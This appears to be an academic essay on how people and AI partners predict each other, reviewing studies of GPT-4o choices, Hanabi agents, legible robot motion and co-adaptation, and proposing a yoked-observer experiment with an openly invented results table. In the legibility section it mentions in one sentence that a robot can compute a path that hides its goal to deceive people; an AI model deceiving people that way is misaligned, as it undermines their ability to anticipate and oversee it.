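Mutual predictability also requires the person to predict the AI. A cook working beside a plate-fetching robot has to predict when it will come back and what it will do if the shelf is empty. She can imagine what she would do in its place, draw on what she has seen it do, or ask for an explanation. She has probably never fetched plates with grippers and a camera, so neither has experience of the other's role.

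### Oneself as a model

When people reason about unfamiliar agents, they tend to start from what they know about people, especially themselves. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, who call this knowledge a "readily accessible base for induction."

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured how much people rely on this. They had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices, such as how many tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o made in the same problems on behalf of a human user. They saw the exact instructions the model had received, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer. These are four of the problems:

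| Problem | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also projected their own preferences. In the first problem, a person who gave away 10 more tokens than another typically predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Everyone was predicting the same number, so these differences can't reflect real differences in the model's behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a problem the participants hadn't answered themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

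Here people make the egocentric error too. Predicting from one's own preferences is reasonable when one knows little about the machine. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, they relied on their own preferences to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate. As Goldman's conditions for simulation would suggest, the method works better when the target resembles the predictor.

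Misjudging an AI in this way can lead people to delegate too much to it, and He and colleagues show that a better AI may leave its users worse off. Suppose a user's own guess misses her ideal choice by 10 tokens, while the AI's choice misses it by 60. If she expects only a fifth of the AI's real error, she thinks it will miss by 12, so she chooses for herself. After an update, the AI misses by 40. She now expects it to miss by 8, so she lets it choose and ends up 40 tokens from her ideal choice instead of 10.

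People don't always expect a machine to behave as a person would, though. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version of the guessing game in the last row of the table. A player who expects the others to choose about 50 should choose a lower number, a player who expects them to reason the same way should go lower still, and this reasoning ends at zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models often mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate.

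Both models, versions from 2023, chose 50. These students therefore expected more reasoning than the models showed, whereas He and colleagues' participants expected less than GPT-4o showed. Neither group seems to have known much about the particular model. The students' mistake did not stop them from winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50, so winning would not have taught them that their forecast was wrong.

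### Generalising from what a machine has done

Experience with a system should be a better guide, but people still have to generalise from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

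Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. The changes followed regular patterns. BERT, a small language model trained on these examples, ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't about 81 per cent of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

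Some of the generalisations would have been sensible about a person but were wrong about the model. Llama 2 correctly worked out who was playing in which position after some footballers traded places, then failed an almost identical question. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed basic arithmetic. Anyone who had seen only the correct answers would reasonably have expected it to get the other questions right.

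Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations would match eight language models. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The weight *α* is larger when mistakes do more harm. With *α* = 1, the score suits somebody who will use the model whenever they are more than 50 per cent confident in it, and with *α* = 99, somebody who needs to be 99 per cent confident. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99 per cent threshold (0.379). A stronger model gives more impressive answers, which may make people too confident in it on questions it will get wrong.

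That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal is weak, and the individual failures are more convincing than the ranking. At the 99 per cent threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

More experience doesn't necessarily correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A study by He and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more often were better at predicting GPT-4o. Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect the model to generalize to related tasks as a person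 would.

People also judge machines by what humans find difficult. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants lowered an AI's rating by about 30 points for missing someone barely visible, and by about 12 points more for missing someone a human would have spotted easily. An easy miss by a human lookout would be a sign of worse mistakes to come, but with a vision system it may only mean that something other than distance or darkness makes people hard for it to detect.

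### Asking the machine

The cook could avoid some of this guesswork by asking the robot what it will do. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), who design software for teams of people and machines, include explanations among the functions that make a machine more predictable. But an explanation helps people predict a machine only if it describes that machine accurately.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. When a model was given only a description of a situation, its statements about how it would behave had a correlation of 0.04 with its actual behaviour, which is almost no relationship. The paper concludes that such models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but no specific model of themselves. Someone trying to predict an assistant's behaviour would learn about as much by asking a different assistant. Training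 a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions, but also changed the behaviour being predicted.

For predicting an AI partner, a commitment about what it will do may be more useful than an explanation of how it reasons. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe "work agreements", which can set limits in advance on what a machine may do. In one of their examples, a naval crew hunts mines with underwater vehicles that can hardly communicate once they have dived, so the crew has to know beforehand how the vehicles will deal with unexpected events. If a vehicle reliably surfaces whenever it loses its position, the crew can predict that without knowing how it reasons, but this works only for situations that someone anticipated.

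### Good scores with a baffling partner

A team can do fairly well even if the person finds the AI hard to understand. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play the card game Hanabi with two AI partners. One was an other-play agent, trained by practising with relabelled copies of itself. The other was SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the order varied between participants. They rated their partner after every game and compared the two at the end.

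The agents' scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.71). Yet people trusted SmartBot more, felt that they and it understood each other better, and preferred playing with it. Mental workload was the only other comparison without a clear winner. Some people apparently found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

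Even people who scored very well with the other-play agent could dislike it. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 points in a game with it, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One had earned 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Experienced players judged the other-play agent much more harshly than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts usually recognise a familiar kind of situation and know what to do, but can't when a partner's moves don't fit the patterns they know. Novices know fewer conventions, so the agent violates fewer of their expectations.

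These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the agents, not how accurately they could predict them. Nobody had to say what the agent would do next, and people can have clear but mistaken ideas about an AI, as the students in the guessing game did. Comparing two agents also can't show whether people dislike learned agents in general.

In a larger experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of Hanabi agents from 241 people. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated, perhaps because they start from the literal meaning of hints, which leaves a new partner less to work out. An agent's game score again only weakly predicted how people rated it.

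### Movements that reveal a goal

The questionnaire in the 2021 experiment had separate items for "predictability" and "legibility", a distinction that comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines them as two properties that can conflict. A movement is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement.

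Both definitions assume that people expect efficient movement. If *C*(*ξ*) is the cost of a path *ξ*, such as its length, then

predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*(*ξ*))

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal, *G*, averaged over the movement:

legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G* | *ξ* up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

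The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the beginning, for example the time remaining, so an early clue counts for more than a late one. The observer's probability comes from a version of inverse planning. If the hand has moved from its start, *S*, to a point *Q*, then

P(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(*V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*) − *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*Q*))

where *V*<sub>*G*</sub> is the cost of the cheapest path to *G* from each point. A goal becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it.

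Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart on a table, and a robot's hand starts midway between them and 40 cm in front. It is reaching for the cup on the right. It can go straight there, or it can first head for a point halfway forward and 15 cm to the right, then come back in towards the cup. If every 5 cm of path counts as one unit of cost and the cups are equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for the right-hand cup rises as follows:

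| Distance moved forward | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |

If these three points have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path has a legibility of about 0.67 and the swinging path about 0.82. But the swinging path is 4.4 cm longer, so its predictability is 42 per cent of the straight path's. An observer who already knew which cup the robot was heading for might wonder what it was doing.

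Exaggerating a robot's movement helps people infer its goal only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had robots deliberately depart from the expected path, within a set limit. Observers inferred the goal better within that limit, but movement beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible movement improved the team's performance when people and a robot worked on a task together, and made people more comfortable with the robot. A robot can also use the same mathematics to deceive people by calculating a path that hides its goal.

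For this, the robot needs a model of what the observer will infer, but it doesn't need to have held the human role. Here, its designers supplied the model as a general assumption about efficient movement. The model can be wrong if, for example, the person is sitting at the side of the table, level with the cups, where she may hardly notice the hand swinging to the right. The robot could discover this by moving its camera to her seat, so experience of her position might improve its picture of what she can see. It could also calculate her view from the layout of the room.

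### Taking the machine's position

Doing a machine's task isn't enough to reveal its policy, as an experiment by He and colleagues shows. Participants faced nearly all the same choices as GPT-4o and made their own decisions before predicting the model's. They still predicted it badly, and leaned towards their own answers. The experiment had no group that predicted without choosing first, so it doesn't prove that choosing first was useless or harmful.

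Operating a robot by remote control is a better example, because it imposes some of the machine's limits on the person. An operator who sees only through the robot's camera would soon learn that a plate below the arm is out of view, much as the infants who wore a blindfold learned what a blindfolded adult could see. She would also learn how slowly the arm turns. But she makes the robot's decisions while she operates it, so she doesn't learn which of two clear routes it will take when its own software is in control.

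One solution is for the robot to learn its partner's preferences, as Nikolaidis and Shah's drilling robot did. The operator can then predict the robot's actions from her own preferences.

### When both partners adapt

That solution assumes the person's preferences don't change while the robot learns them. But people also adapt to machines. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting their play. The agents followed fixed policies, so people could learn their habits.

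When both partners change, each is aiming at a moving target. Suppose a cook and a robot pass plates across a long counter. The cook expects to meet the robot 100 cm from the wall, and the robot expects to meet her at 60 cm. After each failed handover, the cook moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the robot's last position, and the robot moves a fraction *b* of the way towards hers. The gap between them then changes according to

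new gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old gap

If only the robot adapts, and adapts completely (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), they meet at the cook's place on the next attempt. If both adapt completely, they swap places and miss each other by 40 cm every time. Each correctly learns where the other was, but both then move, so both predictions are wrong. If each moves a quarter of the way toward the other's last position, the gap shrinks to 20 cm, then 10, then 5, and they settle at 80 cm.

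The cook and the robot settled on 80 cm, a convention neither had before they worked together, and they reached it without doing each other's jobs. The convention also makes older human data less accurate. A model trained on recordings from before the robot arrived would still predict that the cook would be at 100 cm, and more recordings from that period would only increase its confidence in that wrong prediction.

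It helps when one or both partners adapt slowly, and when they can talk to each other. Siu and colleagues point out that Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, neither of which the agents could do. A software update can undo what either partner has learned about the other. If the robot returns with a new policy and waits at 60 cm again, the cook's experience with it will mislead her, and she may not find out until several plates have been dropped.

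A pair that has adapted well may also be poorly prepared for other partners. The cook and the robot at 80 cm are rather like two copies of a self-play agent, which coordinate perfectly through a habit they happened to develop together. If another cook expects the plates at 100 cm, the robot will be off by 20 cm, however reliably it predicts the first cook.

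## How to test whether role experience matters

Suppose one AI has practised 1,000 games as the cook and 1,000 as the plate-fetcher, while another has practised only the 1,000 as the cook. If the first AI predicts human plate-fetchers better, the reason may be that it has fetched plates, that it has had twice as much practice, or that it has seen the kitchen from the fetcher's side of the counter. Giving the second AI 1,000 more games as the cook would equalise the practice, but it still wouldn't have seen what a fetcher sees. Most experiments on role reversal and cross-training have some version of this problem.

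### An observer that never acts

Psychologists can remove the difference by "yoking" two subjects, so that both receive the same events but only one controls them. In the kitchen, an AI called the player would take the fetcher's position. A yoked observer would receive the record of every game, including what the player saw, what it did and what reward followed. The observer would have to forecast each action before seeing it, but would never choose one. The player would train on the same records with the same forecasting exercise, so the only difference would be that the player chose the actions.

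Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built a machine version of this design in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They based it on a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein gave two young animals the same visual input but let only one control the movements that produced it. Only that animal learned to see properly. In the machine version, two networks train on the same data in the same order, but only one, the active network, generates that data by playing. Across 57 Atari video games, the passive network generally played much worse. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

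The main cause seems to be that the passive network can't test its own mistakes. If the active network overrates a move, it tries the move, does badly and lowers its estimate. But the passive network may overrate a move that the active network rarely makes, and then the records contain little to correct the error. When the active network made more random moves, its records covered more possibilities and the passive network did much better relative to the active one.

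An observer that would play badly might still forecast well. To forecast a partner who fetches plates, it mainly needs to know the moves that partner usually makes. The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active network usually made, and less similar values to other moves.

In a computer experiment, unlike one with animals, the observer also has to start from different random settings than the player, as the passive networks did. If it starts as an exact copy of the player and learns from the same records in the same way, it will remain an exact copy and make identical forecasts, because acting changes a program only through what the program learns as a result. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) takes the same precaution with agents that learn to predict their environment.

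The comparison then measures whether it helps to learn from records that respond to the learner's own mistakes. This is narrower than what people usually mean by experience, but it is what playing adds to watching. The observer also sees what the fetcher sees, which a cook watching from across the counter can't. The experimenters could add a group that watches from the cook's side to measure how much the fetcher's view helps.

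### Four kinds of agent

The two roles have to be different, as in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, where one player only fetches and the other only cooks. The experimenters train every agent to cook, then test it as the cook with a human fetcher. They can't use ordinary self-play for the training, because the same network would play both roles and every agent would get experience of fetching. Each cook has to train with a separate network as its fetcher.

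The task must also make prediction worthwhile, so an agent's best action should depend on what its partner is like. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) calls this "collaborative pressure". Limiting how much of the kitchen each partner can see and adding a second recipe should create some of this pressure. The task in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) is another candidate because its two kinds of agent see different things and can take different actions, but the experimenters would have to adapt it for human players.

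The other factor is whether an agent trains on human data. After the player and its observer finish training on the fetcher's position, the experimenters copy both. One copy of each trains on recorded games by human fetchers. The other trains on the same number of games by unfamiliar artificial fetchers, so that the copies with human data don't also have more data. Each training run therefore produces two players and two observers, with one of each trained on human data.

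Crossing role experience with human data shows whether the data make the experience redundant. Gerson, Meyer and colleagues (2017) did something similar with people in *Unravelling the contributions of motor experience and conceptual knowledge in action perception*. Over a week, participants practised using an unfamiliar tool, such as chopsticks, and memorised facts about someone who used a tool oddly, such as eating with pliers. When they later watched such actions, the practice had increased activity in the brain's motor system and the facts had reduced it, with no sign that either effect depended on the other (p = 0.92). The study measured brain activity but did not test how well people predicted the actions.

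### Measuring prediction in both directions

Experimenters can score the AI's forecasts of the person with log loss, the prediction loss from the Hanabi challenge:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *h*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the person's next action at time *t*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is everything the AI has observed up to then, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A lower loss is better. Guessing evenly among Overcooked's six actions gives a loss of 1.79, using natural logarithms. A harder and fairer comparison is a forecaster that uses only how often people take each action.

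The AI shouldn't get credit for recognising what the person is already doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues had language models forecast a partner's actions in simulated household tasks, scored them both leniently and strictly to separate recognition from anticipation, and found that part of the models' apparent accuracy came from recognition. In the kitchen, the experimenters could limit scoring to moments when the person is about to start something new, such as fetching a plate.

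For the person's forecasts of the AI, a simple proportion is enough:

*A* = correct forecasts / all forecasts

The game pauses at unpredictable moments, and the person predicts the AI's next action by choosing from a short list. To show that they can predict the AI, people have to be right more often than if they always chose its most common action. Pauses may disturb the team's rhythm, so the team scores should come from separate games without pauses.

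The third measure is the gap between self-play and cross-play. Since these cooks never work with their own copies, the fetcher from the same training run takes the copy's place:

*G* = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *J*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *f*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (1/(*K*(*K* − 1))) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *J*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *f*<sub>*j*</sub>)

*J* is the average score, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is a cook from run *i*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fetcher it trained with, and *K* is the number of runs. A small gap can also come from low scores with every partner. In one of the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, fictitious co-play agents averaged 22 points with their own copies and 1 with other agents. Self-play agents averaged 172 with their own copies and 36 with other agents, so they had a much larger gap but still did better with other agents.

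Finally, there is the team's return with new people:

*R* = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *S*<sub>*m*</sub>

*S*<sub>*m*</sub> is the score of the AI's first game with person *m*, and *M* is the number of people. These scores matter most in practice, but they can't replace the forecasts. When Szlatincsán and colleagues told their models to predict the partner before acting, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons.

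### A hypothetical result

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose a forecaster that uses only how often people take each action has a log loss of 1.40, and that always predicting the AI's most common action is right 40 per cent of the time.

| Fetcher's position | Human data | AI's log loss on people, *L* | People's accuracy about the AI, *A* | Gap, *G* | Team return, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
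| Watched | No | 1.30 | 55% | 60 | 100 |
| Played | No | 1.20 | 54% | 52 | 108 |
| Watched | Yes | 0.90 | 57% | 45 | 130 |
| Played | Yes | 0.88 | 41% | 44 | 122 |

The observers without human data beat the simple forecaster, 1.30 versus 1.40. If that difference were reliable, neither role experience nor human data would be necessary for predicting people in this task.

Playing would still be useful, but human data replace most of what it contributes. It lowers the loss by 0.10 for agents without human data and by only 0.02 for agents with them. Agents that have played still gain a lot from human data, which lower their loss by a further 0.32. An observer with human data also predicts people much better than a player without such data.

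The agents in the last row predict people best, but people can hardly predict them. Perhaps the agents anticipate what a person will do and change their own plans before the person sees any reason for the change. Their teams still score higher than the teams without human data.

Playing the human role raised team returns by 8 points without human data and lowered them by 8 points with it. The log loss shows no sign that fetching plates interfered with what the AI learned about people, so the experimenter should look at what people expected of the AI to explain the drop. An experimenter who recorded only team returns would likely conclude that it had interfered. The gap doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures only how well the agents work with other machines.

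### What each account predicts

Simulation theory, the theory-theory and hybrid accounts don't make exact numerical predictions, but they do lead us to expect different patterns:

| Test | Simulation | Theory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players against observers, without human data | Players forecast better, mainly where people act as the AI would | Little difference, because both have the same information | Players forecast somewhat better, mainly in unfamiliar situations |
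| Adding human data | Helps if it makes the AI's own decisions, or the beliefs and goals it imagines, more human | Helps players and observers about equally | Helps both and reduces the players' advantage |
| Errors about people with different habits | Lean towards what the AI would do | Lean towards what the AI has seen most often | Lean towards what the AI would do until it has enough data |
| Changing the AI's own habit | Its forecasts of people change too | Its forecasts stay the same | Its forecasts change where it has seen few people |

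The hypothetical result fits a hybrid account best. But a theory-theorist could say the players had better evidence, because their records happened to correct their own mistakes. So an advantage for players is weak evidence of simulation, and the errors are more informative.

Egocentric errors are the distinguishing sign of simulation, but experimenters can't count every forecast that matches the AI's own choice as one. A skilled AI usually prefers the best action, so it may predict that action only because it overestimates people's skill. That mistake is easy to make. In an experiment described in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), people moved through a grid towards an assigned goal, and a model that assumed they would act optimally predicted only about 45 per cent of their actions.

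A better test uses choices between equally good actions, such as whether the fetcher leaves a plate at the left or right end of the counter. Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong predictions about these choices, and 70 match what it would have done in the fetcher's place. If only 50 match what an AI from another training run would have done, that suggests an egocentric bias.

Even this isn't conclusive, because an observer whose player always left plates on the left may expect everyone to do so, without simulating anyone. The experimenters could instead retrain the AI to leave plates on the right, without training its forecasts any further. If it then expects people to leave plates on the right too, it is probably using its own policy to predict them. This test is informative only if the network developed its own way of forecasting. If the designers had made it consult its policy, or had put the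 forecasts in a separate network, that choice would have determined the result in advance.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a similar manipulation with language models that had learned to predict their own answers. After further training changed a model's answers, the model predicted its new answers rather than its old ones.

With people, researchers have to influence the motor system instead. In *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction* (2018), Unenaka, Ikudome and colleagues had 12 varsity basketball players and 12 less-skilled students predict the outcome of free throws. Imitating the movement while watching made the less-skilled students more accurate, as we might expect if people predict others partly through their own motor system.

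### Sources of error

In a computer experiment, the units of replication are the separately trained agents, not the games they play. Even a million games by one agent can't show whether its training went unusually well or badly. In the Hanabi challenge, for example, Dizdarević and colleagues trained one self-play agent and one fictitious co-play agent. Their 1,000 test games measure fairly precisely how well those two agents play with the human proxies, but not how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

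Pairing agents with each other can also make a sample look larger than it is. Gessler and colleagues' ten self-play agents form 90 pairings, counting both ways of assigning the two positions. In Forced Coordination, the pairings' cross-play scores had a standard deviation of 70. If the 90 pairings were independent, the standard error would be about 7. But they aren't independent, because each agent appears in 18 of them. With ten independent results, the standard error would be about 22.

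The hypothetical experiment would therefore need many training runs. Suppose the difference in log loss between a player and its observer has a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenters need approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.10)² ≈ 31.4

or 32 runs. It would take about 98 to show that human data reduce the advantage of playing from 0.10 to 0.02, if the advantages with and without human data vary independently.

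With five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.25 on either side of the observed difference. Even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with an advantage more than twice as large as the one in the table. Kovač and colleagues report that an agent which had played one role with a partner learned the other role no faster than one that had practised alone. A null result can show that role experience has little effect only if the confidence interval excludes every difference large enough to matter. If the observed difference were zero, it would take about 62 runs to exclude differences above 0.05.

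The experiment also needs enough people, and each person is new to this kind of AI only once. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people each played rounds with three different agents. Having each person play with several agents is an efficient way to compare them, but habits may carry over from one round to the next, so the order of the agents has to vary from person to person.

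Human proxies would be cheaper, but *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) acknowledges that the quality and quantity of the human data limit what its proxy can do. A proxy built from the same recordings used to train some of the agents would also favour those agents. Nor could a proxy provide the second measure, because it copies what people do in the kitchen, not what they expect the AI to do.

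The description "without human data" is also rarely literally true. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that its agent played successfully with people without training on real human data. But its designers had slowed the agent down to match human players, who typically take three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten. A reward for delivering soup on plates also contains human knowledge. If all four kinds of agent have the same rewards and interface, this knowledge needn't bias the comparison, but it limits what experimenters can conclude about an AI that knows nothing about people.

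A pretrained language model can't belong to the groups that have no human data. Researchers could still give some models extra records from the kitchen, but they would be measuring the value of additional human data.

### How close existing experiments come

No published experiment appears to meet all of these requirements. Several have compared playing with watching, but they measured something else or didn't fully match the experience. In *Watch and Learn*, researchers filmed people practising two conflicting movement tasks and showed the films to yoked observers. Watching was better than practising for learning one task after the other, but the study measured people's own performance, not their predictions of others.

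*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes an experiment by Aglioti and colleagues in which expert basketball players predicted successful free throws before the ball left the thrower's hand. They did this better than coaches and sports journalists with similar visual experience, which suggests that playing improves prediction more than watching alone. But the experiment didn't randomly assign people to these careers, so the players may have been better at reading movement before they took up the sport.

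Binder and colleagues matched the data more closely. They trained one language model to predict its own answers and another to predict the same answers from the same number of examples. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them. GPT-4o was in effect a yoked observer, although the study tested self-prediction rather than prediction of a partner.

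The advantage may have come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found models generally predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no greater than this effect would explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged self-knowledge as mixed. Similarity could also explain an advantage in the kitchen experiment, so the experimenters should measure how similar each AI's actions are to each person's.

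*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) also varied role experience, using populations of ten artificial agents that developed symbols for describing images to each other. When the agents alternated between speaking and listening, they developed one shared language and reached a 95 per cent success rate after about 500,000 interactions. When half of them always spoke and half always listened, reaching that rate took about 20 million interactions, and each speaker kept its own way of using the symbols.

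Taking both roles may therefore make agents easier to predict by giving them shared habits rather than insight into each other. But only the alternating agents had also trained to imitate, so the roles may not explain the whole difference. In an earlier set of communication games, *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) found that its results were the same whether or not agents switched roles.

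Studies that measure predictions of people's behaviour don't include the yoked observer. Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained with and without human data, but the agents without it had practised both positions. Szlatincsán and colleagues had two partners in different positions predict each other, with 14 types of action for the "human" and 9 for the robot, but a language model played the human.

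Zhang and colleagues' agent may be the best starting point, because it already forecasts people's movements after training only with artificial partners. Researchers would have to move it to a kitchen where the positions differ, control which position it practises, and add yoked observers and human recordings. They would also have to ask the people in the kitchen what they expect the agent to do next.
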